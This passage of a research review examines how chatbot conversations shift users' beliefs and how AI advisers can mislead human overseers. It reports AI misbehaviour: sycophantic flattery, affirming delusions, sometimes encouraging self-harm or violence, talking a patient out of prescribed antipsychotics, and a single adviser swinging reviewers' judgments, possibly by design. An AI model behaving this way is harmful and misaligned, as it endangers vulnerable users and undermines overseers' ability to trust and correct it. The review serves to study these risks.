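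Some effects appeared early and persisted. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering model than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The researchers estimated that feeling understood explained 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful 48%, and a better mood 34%. The three explanations must overlap, since the percentages add up to more than 100%. The percentages are also weaker evidence than the difference itself, because the researchers did not assign these feelings at random.

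People who used the flattering model were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs replication.

Three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). Rathje and colleagues had found that brief conversations with flattering chatbots inflated people's view of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The topics may explain the different results, since arguing about gun control and asking for advice about a friend involve different parts of a person's self-image.

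The final surveys came at the end of the three weeks, so the experiment did not measure whether any changes lasted after people stopped using the chatbots. It also reset the chat history after every conversation. A chatbot that remembers its users could have stronger effects, because it can repeat their views back to them from one week to the next.

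## Records of real conversations and case reports

The longest of these experiments ran for a few weeks, and the researchers chose the subject and the model's instructions. Outside experiments, some people have talked with a chatbot for months about whatever they liked. Companies keep logs of such conversations, a few users have given theirs to researchers, and psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during heavy chatbot use. None of these records has a control group, so they seldom show why a change happened.

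### Persuasion techniques in ordinary answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied how often language models use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. They simulated the conversations instead of collecting real ones, with language models playing both sides. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. The simulated user followed one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Five models answered, either with minimal instructions or with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, producing 6,000 conversations in total.

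Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, checked all the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 69% of replies, followed by framing, at 34%. In conversations about mental health, the models relied more on emotional support, and 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall.

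The near-100% figure reflects the breadth of the list of techniques more than the models' behavior, since almost any useful answer gives reasons, and giving reasons can count as logical appeal. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing a technique need not persuade anyone, and no real users took part. They also found techniques in 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, but models tend to write longer replies than people do, which leaves more room for techniques.

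The instruction to persuade raised the share of replies with framing by 18 percentage points and cut the share that encouraged users to reflect from about 21% to 4%. Most of the earlier experiments gave their persuaders similar instructions, so the effects they measured may differ from those of a chatbot that is only answering a question.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* is a study of about 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, could not see whether a user's beliefs or values had changed, so they rated each conversation's potential to distort them on four levels, from none to severe. They then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The rates below combine the paper's figures with those in a summary by Anthropic.

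| What could be distorted | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the model | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

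The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, which is why more actions appear in it than in the column before.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement. The researchers say the rates are not precise estimates.

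A deeper problem is that the measure of value judgments records who made the judgment, not whether the person's values changed. A woman who asks the model twenty times whether she was wrong, and each time hears what she already thought, would score high although her values are the same. Someone who adopted a new standard after one well-argued answer might score zero. So we can't infer from the rate of 1 in 2,100 how many people's values changed.

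In conversations about beliefs, the model often agreed emphatically with a user's suspicion and seldom made things up itself. The user built on the agreement and the story grew, for example from an odd encounter at work into surveillance by an intelligence agency. Conversations about value judgments mostly did not escalate. People kept asking for a verdict on one situation, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and usually accepted it. In both cases users asked for what they got, unlike participants in experiments where the model is instructed to change their minds.

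The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's judgment, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average.

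Training directly on these ratings might therefore reward distorting answers, just as it might reward flattery. The researchers tested this risk with one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training, which score answers by how much people would like them. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out distorting answers, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to choose among them. This barely changed the share of distorting answers, so the scores neither strongly favoured distortion nor selected against it.

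Distortion also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because users changed, or only because they chose to rate different kinds of conversations. For instance, as models fail less often at simple tasks, people have less reason to complain about those tasks, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

### The difficulty of counting rare cases

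OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis (loss of contact with reality) or mania (extreme energy and elation), and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Estimates of how common such rare events are depend heavily on the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a million users are psychotic, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,100 people, about 1,000 of whom are not psychotic. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its method to a medical test for a rare disease.

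Even an exact figure would not show what ChatGPT had caused. People with psychosis use chatbots as other people do, and their symptoms will appear in their messages. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know the rate among similar people who don't use one, or whether the rate changed after the model did. OpenAI did change its model and reports 65% fewer undesirable replies in difficult conversations about mental health, but in its announcement it did not say whether users' symptoms changed.

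### Nineteen chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

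The researchers read the logs to compile a list of 28 behaviours, then used a version of Gemini to label every message. Flattery or similar affirmation appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide.

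In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. They sometimes encouraged violence when users expressed violent thoughts, but the paper gives the share as 17% in one place and a third in another.

These labels contain many errors too. Two researchers reread all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. A detector's flags would probably be wrong more often on ordinary traffic, where such messages are much rarer.

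Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both declare love and talk longer.

How the researchers found participants limits the conclusions even more. People who spent months discussing AI consciousness and came to no harm don't join a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. If harmless logs of the same length contain as much flattery, flattery alone does not explain the harm. Moore and colleagues say their list of behaviours can't distinguish delusional conversations from others.

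### Who influenced whom

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may be feeding it or only repeating it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two using logs from 19 people, probably almost the same logs, so the two papers are not independent evidence. For each message, a language model labelled whether the writer endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades as the conversation goes on:

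influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

Here β is the initial strength, λ is the speed of fading, and n counts later messages by the party under influence. The researchers fitted the model again without any influence from chatbot to user, and it predicted the messages much less well. The fitted values give these influences, calculated from the formula:

| Later messages | Chatbot's influence on the user (β = 1.25, λ = 0.86) | User's influence on the chatbot (β = 5.68, λ = 1.51) |
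|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 5.68 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Influence is measured in log-odds, so an influence of 1.25 raises the chance that a user's next message endorses a delusion from 5% to about 15%. A user's influence on the chatbot is far stronger at first, and can raise the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion from about 7% to 96%.

When Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbots' influence as longer-lasting, they mean that it lasted a few messages. The table does not show whether a belief lasted overnight or for a month. Influence can still build up within a conversation if new delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded. The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

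The researchers acknowledge that one event predicting another doesn't prove causation, and that an experiment feeding people's delusions would be unethical. The model that labelled the messages also missed about a fifth of the users' delusional ones. If it missed one and the chatbot repeated the idea, the user's next delusional message would seem to follow from the chatbot's. The labelling model also read the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional.

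### Three patients

A chatbot could cause delusions in a healthy person, worsen an existing illness, or supply the theme of a delusion that would have arisen anyway. Radio and television have long supplied such themes. Case reports help to tell these possibilities apart because they describe a person's history in more detail than chat logs do.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI.

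His transcript with GPT-4o begins after he took the drugs. The chatbot advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. It told him that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed", and suggested ways to market his revelations. After he reached hospital, it played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

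Doctors detained him for assessment. His treatment combined olanzapine, sleeping pills, therapy and a ban on ChatGPT, and his delusions subsided over the following weeks. Because he received all of these together, nobody can say what the ban contributed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's role speculative. His initial refusal of treatment is better evidence that the chatbot influenced him, though he later declined olanzapine again while his use of chatbots was restricted.

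*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the illness clearly came before the chatbot use. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis in a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. During six weeks of medication, he improved little and began to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

The order is less clear in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), which reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages, beginning three months before she came to hospital, in which a chatbot had implied that she had supernatural powers. But her symptoms had begun only a week before her admission, and she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness.

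None of the three reports establishes that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, reaches the same conclusion about the wider evidence and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. The cases fit this explanation, but they would also fit one in which the chatbot only echoed delusions the patients already had. Researchers could test the proposal by comparing chatbot use in the months before a first psychotic episode with use by similar people who stayed well.

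### What months of conversation add

Even so, these records contain evidence that a ten-minute experiment can't provide. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, a series of sessions might greatly change someone's beliefs or values even though each session looked harmless and produced no measurable change.

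Records of conversations also show what people do after their beliefs change, whereas participants in experiments usually only rate their beliefs on a slider. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who adopted false beliefs and then ended relationships, sent hostile messages and prepared public announcements. Most of them expressed no regret.

Conversation logs and case reports lack measurements of belief before the first conversation and after the last. A log begins with the user's first message, when the delusion may already have formed, and ends with the last. Interviews can fill in some of the history, but people who now feel harmed by a chatbot may remember their earlier selves as more sensible than they were.

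*DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models 589 real conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and compared the new replies with the original ones. Current models still showed behaviours typical of these spirals. Because every model receives the same history, differences between their replies can't come from differences between users. But the test ends at the model's reply, so it can't show whether a better answer would have changed what the user believed.

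## Why some changes lasted and others faded

Unlike the chat logs, some of the controlled experiments include a second measurement weeks or months after the conversation, and the results varied widely. The drop in conspiracy beliefs was just as large after two months, while most of the change in political opinions had disappeared after one month.

The table compares these follow-ups. The figures on conspiracy beliefs come from Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The political figures come from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, 2026), and the 2026 team also measured donations. Lyu and colleagues studied verdicts on moral dilemmas, Teng and colleagues studied judgments of everyday wrongs, and *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* covers humility.

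In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. They rated their warmth towards Republicans after the chat and again a week later.

| What changed | People | Gap | Right after | At follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
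| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 774 | 2 months | 16.8 points | No detectable change | About 100% (86% to 114%) |
| Political attitudes, 2025 | Part of a sample of 29,560 | 1 month | About 9 points | 3 to 4 points | 36% and 42% |
| Political attitudes, 2026 | 2,782 | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% (3% to 26%) |
| Donations, AI's lead over canvassers | Part of a sample of 2,888 | About 4.5 months | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence | 10% (0% to 34%) |
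| Moral dilemmas, rule-based score | 124 | 2 weeks | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 | 59% (19% to 99%) |
| Moral dilemmas, outcome-based score | 124 | 2 weeks | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 | 74% (37% to 112%) |
| Judgments of everyday wrongs | 53 | 2 weeks | 0.107 on an index | 0.128 | 120% (4% to 235%) |
| Intellectual humility | 400 | 2 weeks | 0.19 points out of 7 | 0.19 points | About 100% (51% to 149%) |
| Warmth towards Republicans | 924 of 1,104 returned | 1 week | Large | d of about 0.15 | Mostly gone |

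The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals. They treat the immediate effect as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. The experiments also differ in subject, model, scale and participants, so the table can't prove any single explanation, though it can show which ones can't account for the results by themselves.

### The passage of time

Effects usually shrink with time, but time alone doesn't explain which of these changes lasted. The Democrats' extra warmth had mostly gone after a week, while the changes in moral verdicts were still more than half their original size after two weeks. Conspiracy belief showed no sign of returning to its earlier level, even slowly, after ten days or two months.

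In the two political studies, retention was lower after the longer gap, but more of the effect survived than a constant monthly rate of loss would predict. If the effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, as the 2025 result would suggest, about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would be left after ten months. The 2026 study found 14%, and the lower end of its interval was 3%.

The two studies used different models and mostly different issues, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. It seems more likely that part of the change disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly, if at all. Someone might forget nearly everything a chatbot told her about rent control but remember one argument that struck her as right.

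### Facts and preferences

Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because those beliefs concern facts. Someone who accepts the evidence that no second gunman shot at Kennedy has no obvious reason to change their mind again. Support for a housing policy, by contrast, depends on its cost, its fairness and who gains from it. A conversation that emphasises the cost doesn't change a person's other concerns, and they may give those concerns their usual weight the next time they think about the policy.

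Both follow-ups in this comparison used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 family, so the model is unlikely to explain why their results differed. But corrected beliefs about facts can fade too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a personalised AI dialogue with a textbook correction of common myths. The dialogue worked better at first, but much of its advantage had disappeared two months later. Both groups still did better than a neutral control group. The false memories that a chatbot induced in an earlier experiment also lost about a third of their margin over the control group within a week. Moral verdicts, which are not beliefs about facts, held up fairly well for two weeks.

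The conspiracy experiment also can't show whether the change lasted because the model argued from facts or because its conclusions were true. The model argued against theories that were nearly all false, so a participant who looked further into the subject would mostly have found more evidence supporting the model. None of these experiments measured how long people go on believing a false theory if nobody corrects it.

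### Hearing the other side

After a conversation ends, people go back to their newspapers, friends and colleagues. Someone who has given up a conspiracy theory will find that most of these sources support the new view, while someone who has come to favour a tax cut will soon hear from people who oppose it.

The control group hears the same news as the treated group, so later arguments can shrink an effect only if they move the two groups by different amounts. This could easily happen, because the treated group has just heard a long, one-sided case and may not know the replies to it. When those replies appear in a newspaper, they will matter more to the people the case convinced.

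One result from the 2025 study fits this explanation. Retention was 36% for conversations on a list of ten issues in prominent areas such as immigration and taxation, and 42% for conversations on a list of several hundred issues, many of them narrower. People presumably hear less about the narrower issues. But the difference in retention is small, and the two lists differed in other ways.

The donation results are evidence against the idea that changes fade because people hear opposing arguments. The AI's effect on giving to Save the Children was no longer detectable after four and a half months, though few people would have kept hearing arguments against the charity in that time. A better explanation is that people forgot the facts about the charity or lost the generous mood. But none of the studies tracked what people read or discussed between the conversation and the follow-up, so the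 influence of opposing arguments remains a guess.

### How hard people thought

The elaboration likelihood model is a standard psychological theory about which changes of mind last. As Hölbling and colleagues describe it, people are persuaded either by weighing the arguments (the central route) or by relying on cues, such as whether the speaker seems credible (the peripheral route). They are more likely to weigh arguments when the subject matters to them and they know enough to judge it. Changes that come from less thorough thinking tend to fade sooner.

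This could explain much of the table. Participants in the conspiracy study discussed a theory they chose, and the model responded to the evidence they gave for it. The humility conversation took people through stages based on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to order learning tasks from understanding an idea to producing something new with it. By the end, participants were inventing their own examples. In the political studies, a computer picked the issue, and many participants may have had little interest in it.

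Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) were able to check one prediction of the theory. Their AI's long, instant messages may have given people less chance to think of objections than the human persuaders' short, slow ones did. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster. They did not find this, but their retention figures are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference in that direction. Comparing the unrestricted AI with the version that had to write like a human would be a fairer test, because the persuader would otherwise be the same.

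*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* considers a related idea, that a chat makes a correction easier to take in and that people tend to accept what they take in easily. An advantage of this kind might not last, but a shrinking advantage is weak evidence for the idea. If a dialogue improves scores by 20 points and a textbook by 12, and both effects then halve, the dialogue's lead falls from 8 points to 4 even though both faded at the same rate. The paper acknowledges that ordinary decay after a single session could explain its result.

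None of these experiments measured how carefully people thought. The theory fits the pattern, but it is easy to decide after the fact that the lasting changes must have involved deeper thinking.

### Small samples

Apart from the conspiracy experiment, the studies with the highest retention are among the smallest. Most of their intervals are wide enough to include both a loss of more than half the effect, as with political persuasion, and no loss at all, as with conspiracy beliefs.

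The clearest example is the study by Teng and colleagues, which measured how far people's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, as a proportion of the first rating. On this index, the gap between the persuasive and the neutral chatbot was 0.107 right after the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later, which looks like growth. The paper gives a Cohen's d of 0.18 for the first gap and 0.41 for the second.

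These values are hard to reconcile with the paper's averages and standard deviations. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of the scores gives a d of about 0.85 right after the conversation and 0.49 two weeks later. The gap was slightly larger at follow-up, but the scores were about twice as spread out. Depending on the measure, the effect seems to grow by a fifth or shrink by two-fifths, and a sample of about 50 people is too small to be confident in either conclusion.

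Small studies are also more likely to be published when their results are striking. Hölbling and colleagues found a possible sign of this in research comparing AI with human persuaders. A standard test suggested that smaller studies reported different effects from larger ones (p = 0.018), although a second check found no missing studies. The same bias could affect follow-ups, since a small study that found no lasting change would make a less interesting paper.

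The conspiracy result is more precise, but it comes from a single follow-up in a study whose data needed correction. The researchers told *Science* that their corrected results match the originals, but the journal was still evaluating them when Phelan announced its warning. Independent replication would help more, and Brendan Nyhan says his team has reproduced the results twice, but Retraction Watch doesn't mention whether the team recontacted participants months later.

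### Effects that only look lasting

Some changes may seem to last because of how researchers measure them. The most familiar worry is demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand effects can't easily explain changes that last for months. Their argument is strongest for the conspiracy study, where the whole effect lasted. In the 2026 political study, it applies only to the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9.

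Follow-up answers may also reflect a wish to please the researchers. People answer the same question for the same research team, and anyone who remembers the conversation can still guess which answer the researchers would like. That wish has probably weakened by then, but nobody has measured whether it has. Using real money guards against this problem better than a delay does, and the one follow-up that used money found no detectable effect.

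A change may also appear to last because participants remember their earlier ratings. A participant who moved from 70 to 50 may remember answering "about 50" and repeat it two weeks later without having thought about the subject since. A control group doesn't remove this bias, because its members would repeat their own unchanged ratings and the difference between the groups would stay the same.

Longer gaps between surveys make it less likely that people are just repeating answers they remember. Lyu and colleagues chose two weeks because earlier persuasion research treated that as long enough to limit the effect of memory, but people may remember a verdict on a vivid dilemma for longer than a number on a slider. Memory is a much less plausible explanation after ten months, particularly since each political rating was the average of three answers. In the conspiracy study, belief in theories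 that nobody had discussed was still lower after two months, and few people would remember their ratings of 15 theories for that long.

When a follow-up asks about a new event, participants can't simply recall their earlier answers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about a later attack in their work on unfolding events and found mixed results. But a question about a new event measures whether doubt spread, and a person could keep her new view of the first event without applying it to the second. Their larger follow-up found no effect on beliefs about the second event, and the researchers suggest this may be because it attracted less conspiratorial thinking to begin with. Average belief was 48 on the 100-point scale, compared with 63 for the murder of Charlie Kirk.

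Researchers usually check attrition by comparing return rates across groups, which were similar in the experiment on warmth towards Republicans and in the 2026 political study. This is reassuring, but two groups can lose equal numbers of different people, such as annoyed people from one and bored people from the other. Reweighting corrects for differences in traits that researchers measured. Assuming that everyone who left went back to their first rating accounts for most of the unmeasured differences. If all 34 people who dropped out of the experiment by Lyu and colleagues had left after talking with the model and had returned to their old views, retention on the rule-based score would be roughly 46% instead of 59%.

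Regression to the mean is the easiest of these problems to rule out, because doing so takes only a comparable control group measured at every stage. In the second conspiracy experiment, belief fell by 19.4% in the treated group and by only 2.9% among the controls. Lyu and colleagues had no neutral group in their first experiment, but any drift common to both of their groups would cancel out in the comparison. The study by Teng and colleagues is more vulnerable to regression to the mean.

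### When people do the persuading

Most changes faded in the 2026 study, as they also do when the persuader is human. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites earlier research in which the effects of a single conversation between members of opposing parties faded within three months.

The effects of social pressure without any argument seem to fade even faster. In an experiment Huang, Kendrick and Yu reported in 2014, people rated the attractiveness of faces and then learned how a group had rated the same faces. Their own ratings moved towards the group's, and the shift was still present three days later but gone after a week.

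Face-to-face canvassing is the best-known exception. In a 2016 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a door-to-door conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers encouraged voters to recall times when others had judged them for being different and to consider the issue from transgender people's perspective.

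The debunking dialogues drew on the listener's own evidence, and the canvassing drew on the listener's own experience. This may be why the effects of both lasted, and it fits the theory that effortful thinking produces durable change. But participants who discussed politics in the 2025 study also wrote down their reasons beforehand, and their opinions mostly drifted back.

In the 2025 study, models told to use deep canvassing, the approach Broockman and Kalla tested, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. That comparison covers only the immediate effect. The main follow-up figures combine all the instructions, so an approach that moves people less at first could still have the larger effect three months later.

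### A study that could separate the explanations

One experiment could test all these explanations by varying them within the same group of people. In the earlier example of a new prison, a model could argue that prisons cut burglary and that the town should therefore build one, while an active control group talked about something else. The researchers would ask everyone how strongly they believe the claim about burglary and how strongly they support the prison.

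| Explanation | What the researchers would vary | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The follow-up date, chosen at random for each person from one week to ten months | Retention depends mainly on the date, whatever the topic or type of conversation |
| Facts and preferences | Nothing, since everyone answers both questions | Belief about burglary holds while support for the prison falls back |
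| Truth | Whether the model argues for the true or the false answer to a harmless factual question | True beliefs last longer |
| Hearing the other side | Whether people receive the best opposing arguments a week later | The effect shrinks more among those who receive them |
| Depth of thinking | Whether people must write their own objections and answer them during the chat | The effect fades less among those who do |
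| Recall | Whether people rate the claim right after the conversation | The later effect is smaller among those with no rating to remember |

The recall test would work because participants would be randomly assigned to give or skip the immediate rating. The two groups would be alike on average, so the researchers could use the immediate effect measured in those who gave a rating for both groups.

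Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 after adjusting for their first ratings. To estimate retention to within ten percentage points either way, researchers would have to measure the later effect to within one point. That would take about 1,700 returning people in each group at each date, or nearly 14,000 for one treated group and one control group at four dates. The 2025 political study recruited more than five times as many people, but most of them answered only once.

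## What the studies show about people who oversee AI

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public who was paid to take a survey. None of them was responsible for training a model or approving a release, and they faced no consequences if they changed their minds for the worse. Overseers differ from them in several ways, some of which should make overseers harder to influence and others easier.

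### Four kinds of overseer

Raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the next model on their choices. The annotators in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) did similar work, rating the plausibility of statements about everyday common sense. Reasons written by a language model considerably changed their ratings, even though people are normally considered the experts on common sense. The paper suggests that people may be especially unlikely to notice this influence because they don't expect it on such questions.

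Auditors examine a system and decide whether its claims and behaviour are acceptable. Judges in experiments on AI debate, who had to decide which of an AI's claims were true, are the closest match. Doctors who check an AI's suggestions also do similar work.

Some staff write a model's principles and decide, for example, when it should put honesty before kindness. They resemble the participants in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), who judged moral dilemmas before a model argued against their judgments. Participants' confidence in a judgment and how difficult they found the case affected whether they reversed it, while their general attitude to AI seemed to matter less. People who write principles may often be unsure, because many of their cases have no precedent, but they can also spend weeks on a sentence.

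Finally, some people deliberate with AI help, such as committee members who question a chatbot before they vote on a policy. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations about 65 policy questions with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it in groups. Opinions moved in a similar way in both, which is reassuring for anyone who regards such polls as a model of how opinions should change. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only in the polls, perhaps because people talking to a model didn't have to answer anyone from the other party.

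Survey participants belong to none of these groups. Even the debate judges were survey participants whom researchers had given an overseer's task.

### Judges who hear one AI or two

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be true or false. Consultancy is closer to the situation of an overseer who relies on one assistant.

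Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o (debate) or one (consultancy), which could cite reference sources, and judged again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, so the single adviser seems to have had hardly any influence.

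Regrouping the paper's figures by whether the adviser was right shows how much influence it had:

| The single adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The adviser both raised and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. A company that checked only whether its assistant changed reviewers' average accuracy could miss both effects.

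Correct advisers were more persuasive than wrong ones. When a correct adviser contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time, compared with 51% when a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who was right. In the latter cases, mainstream judges gave up their correct answer more often than sceptics did (about 60% against 39%), perhaps because the sceptics also distrusted the adviser.

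Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

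Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 participants. It covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

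The result is in the same direction as the earlier study's, but the evidence for debate over consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Final accuracy differed by about nine points, but chance could easily produce a gap that size because, judging by the percentages, the groups had only 80 to 90 people each.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a changed view carries over to related questions. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the interval for the second figure ran from 49% to 67%, so they may still have been guessing.

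Both studies used questions with known answers and recorded the final judgment straight after the exchange. The two debaters were copies of the same model, so if they share a blind spot, neither will point it out to the judge.

### Expertise, warnings and the duty to doubt

Experts should be harder to mislead, just as the confident students were in the quiz experiments. The strongest evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

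Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures somewhat, so the drop compared with reading alone may be smaller. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, although the AI gave them only a category and no argument for it.

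Expertise may protect overseers less than it protects radiologists. In amplified oversight, people use AI help because they can't judge the work alone, so even experts are often working near the limits of their knowledge.

Overseers also know that the system may be wrong, which acts as a constant warning. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not help, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a general warning given before a persuasive conversation. A warning that someone has seen every day for two years may work less well.

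Unlike survey participants, auditors look for faults as part of their job. Jones and colleagues found that students who scored high on need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best. Auditing probably attracts such people. But the radiologists also had a professional duty to be careful, and they were still misled.

People also need feedback to learn when to doubt an adviser. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that had always been wrong talked 21% of students out of a correct answer if they had learned the truth after each earlier conversation, and 48% if they had not. An auditor who approves a system with a hidden fault may not get that feedback for years, if ever.

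Feedback on an adviser's accuracy can also make people easier to mislead. Students who could see that an adviser had been right on every earlier question had good reason to trust it, and on the last question it persuaded 67% of them to drop the correct answer. Reviewers would have the same reason to trust an assistant after months of reliable work, even on the one occasion when it misled them, whether by mistake or by design.

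Participants in these experiments also followed a language model more often than a human adviser (83% against 65%). Flattery was the technique most closely associated with success, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so it may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

### Daily use, colleagues and ordinary assistants

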